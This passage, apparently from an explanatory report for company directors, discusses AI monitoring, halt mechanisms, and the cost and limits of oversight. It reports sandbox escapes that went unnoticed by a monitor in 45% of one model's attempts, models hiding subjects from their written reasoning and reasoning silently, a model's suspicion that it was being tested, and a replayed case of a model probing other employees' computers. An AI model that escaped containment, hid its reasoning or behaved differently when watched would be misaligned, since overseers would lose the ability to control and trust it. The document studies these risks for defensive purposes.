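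The monitor did its part fairly well here. Most of the delay came after a person had started to investigate, and it was far longer than the half hour OpenAI had set in August for the most serious alarms.

### A halt within 35 seconds

In November OpenAI published its revised arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk*. They combine alignment training, limits on what a model can reach, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. The balance changes as a model moves from research to use by staff and then by the public, and each move requires a safety review. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on those limits and on monitoring, because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Once staff use a model for real work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and source code, so OpenAI has to depend more on alignment.

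Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break through the containment so that engineers can repair the gaps they find. In this form of AI oversight, the overseer tests the containment and never has to judge a plan. Because a model might hide a gap it finds, both people and several different models should search.

The monitor now stops the work automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that carries out such decisions. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds, and output also halts if the system fails. The Japanese report adds that the halt happens in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on a researcher remembering to put a stop function in a particular program.

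This is real progress on making an overseer's decisions take effect, but the 35 seconds start only once a person or the monitor has decided to stop the agents. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents at once, on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. If that many agents each took one action every ten seconds, they would take 35,000 actions while the halt took effect, and 900,000 during the 15 minutes that detection took in September. Faster detection would now help more than a faster halt, and the company would still need a gate that blocks or allows irreversible actions before they happen.

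OpenAI has also replayed a small number of internal cases in which a model had misbehaved, this time with a new monitoring system. The system caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged everything the system missed to be low-severity. In one missed case, the model explored other computers without a good reason and tried, unsuccessfully, to get into some that belonged to other employees. The replay is useful evidence that the monitor improved, but weaker evidence that it would catch new kinds of misbehaviour, because OpenAI chose cases it already knew about.

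### What the watching costs

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between kinds of work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company didn't disclose what share of its total computing it monitors, so outsiders can't calculate how much computing the monitoring uses overall.

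Anthropic uses separate models, called *constitutional classifiers*, for the narrower job of checking conversations with Claude and blocking those that would help someone make, for instance, a chemical weapon. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that the first full version needed 23.7% more computing and raised the share of ordinary traffic that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, it reported a version that needed about 1% more computing and refused a total of 0.05% of traffic.

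The saving comes mostly from checking in stages, as OpenAI also does. A very cheap detector checks everything, and a more expensive classifier checks only what the detector flags. Suppose the detector adds 1% to the cost of running a model. The classifier would add 100% if it checked everything, but it checks only 5% of the output, so it adds 5%. Together they add 6%.

In this arrangement, the expensive judge reviews only the plans that the detector flags, so it can't catch any that the detector misses. If the detector flags 90% of harmful plans and the judge recognises 95% of those, the pair catches 85.5%, and even a perfect judge would raise that only to 90%.

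Anthropic's classifiers cost little, which is encouraging for the directors, but the classifiers have an easier job than the company's overseer. The classifiers look for a few known kinds of dangerous information, and the adversary is usually a person who writes a clever request. An overseer that must recognise an unfamiliar way to poison a river needs much more knowledge, so the directors should budget more than 1% for it.

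### Harder to watch

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as they intend. In tests of new models before release, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

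One such property is that models reason in writing. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports the institute's finding that, without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model tested managed only problems that would take six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a given subject out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were explicitly told to leave the subject out, this result doesn't show how often they would do so unprompted.

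AISI also asked models to escape a simulated *sandbox*, an environment that limits what a program can reach. A monitor checked their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts. Earlier models had done so less than 15% of the time, and a newer unnamed model did so 32% of the time.

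Those percentages exclude cases where a model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused 64% of the time, although AISI was testing a pre-release version with the safeguards turned off. It therefore escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all cases (0.36 × 0.45). The company should plan around the 45%, because a profit maximiser wouldn't refuse a profitable escape. Encouragingly, the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated series of actions. Strong containment therefore stops some attempts and makes the rest easier to detect.

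### When the model suspects a test

AISI reports that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

If an overseer suspects that it is being tested, the test could lose most of its value as evidence. Suppose the directors run 1,000 trials on a new overseer and see no bad behaviour. If the trials resemble real work, the directors can be 95% confident that the overseer misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time. But suppose it suspects a test in 960 of them and would behave well in those whatever its motives. From the other 40, the directors can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves less than about 7% of the time when it thinks the work is real.

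A model that considers whether it is being tested won't necessarily act differently because of it. An honest accountant may suspect that a strange invoice is part of an audit and still handle it as usual. The 96% figure shows that good results are hard to interpret, but it doesn't show that the good behaviour was fake.

How often the model suspects a test during real work also matters. If it suspects one 96% of the time in tests and 95% of the time on the job, it can hardly tell them apart, and its suspicion may even deter it from misbehaving. If it suspects one only 5% of the time on the job, the tests reveal little about what it will do there. The directors could estimate the difference by comparing the overseer's written reasoning on planted plans with its reasoning on real ones. But this depends on the overseer writing down its suspicions, which is less certain now that models can do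 more of their thinking silently.

### AI that works on alignment

Chen and colleagues had more success when they set AI agents to work on known faults in small models. The agents' best training methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

Their success is good evidence that AI can help align AI when success can be measured. The company could similarly let agents search for training methods that make its overseer better at finding faults planted in old plans. It has much less reason to trust agents with questions that no test can score, given how poorly models did in *TASTE*.

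A training method that makes a model more honest will improve its score on a deception test, but so might one that makes it better at recognising the test. The agents' search would favour both kinds of method. The directors should therefore keep some tests hidden from the agents and make those tests look as much like ordinary work as possible.

### The people above the overseer

People still make the final decisions in all these arrangements. At OpenAI, an internal safety group can review decisions about a model, and a board committee supervises the process. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company has also begun to let four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) evaluate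 its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Outside assessors are the most valuable of these additions because they don't depend on the company's own view of its monitors.

People may get worse at overseeing AI agents the longer they do it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more plans, reasoning and requests for permission than anyone can follow, so its user approves one request after another and gradually stops reading them. The user also stops doing the underlying work and so loses the skill needed to spot a mistake. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which the better a machine works, the less prepared its operator is for the rare occasion when it fails.

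Careless approval can also make the AI worse, because developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success and train on it. If tired users approve whatever plans are confident and easy to skim, training will produce more plans like that, whether or not they are good.

The evidence for this argument is uneven. Decades of research on automation support the general pattern, and studies have found that people accept a machine's wrong suggestions, particularly if they see them before forming their own view. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents tend to assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. The evidence about long-term harm from AI agents is weaker. Some of it comes from programmers' own accounts, and one study that Mitchell and colleagues cite measured brain activity in people who used a language model to write essays,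 a task very different from supervising a chemical plant.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for someone to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that its user has to authorise during a long plan. This shows that the new job is harder, but people may still be able to learn it.

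An AI overseer could reduce the number of proposals a person has to review. Suppose the company's optimiser makes 1,000 proposals a day. A chemist who spent 30 seconds on each would need more than eight hours. If the overseer settles 980 of them and refers 20, the chemist can spend 25 minutes on each in the same time. But if only one referred proposal in 500 is harmful, the chemist will see one about every 25 working days and approve hundreds of others in between, so the overseer makes it harder for the chemist to stay attentive.

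Many of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues collect would help this chemist. The company could plant a known bad proposal among the 20 each day, which would keep the chemist alert and measure how many such proposals get through. The chemist could record a judgement before seeing the overseer's. People could take turns at the job, and nobody whose bonus depends on the optimiser's profits should do it. Chemists should also regularly assess a plan without AI, so that some people still know how to do it.

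These measures take time, and early evidence suggests that people dislike systems designed to stop them from relying too much on AI. Tracking how carefully reviewers work is also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. The planted proposals and the unaided practice are probably still worthwhile, because a chemist who hasn't worked through a groundwater problem alone for five years would struggle to notice that the overseer's forecast is wrong.
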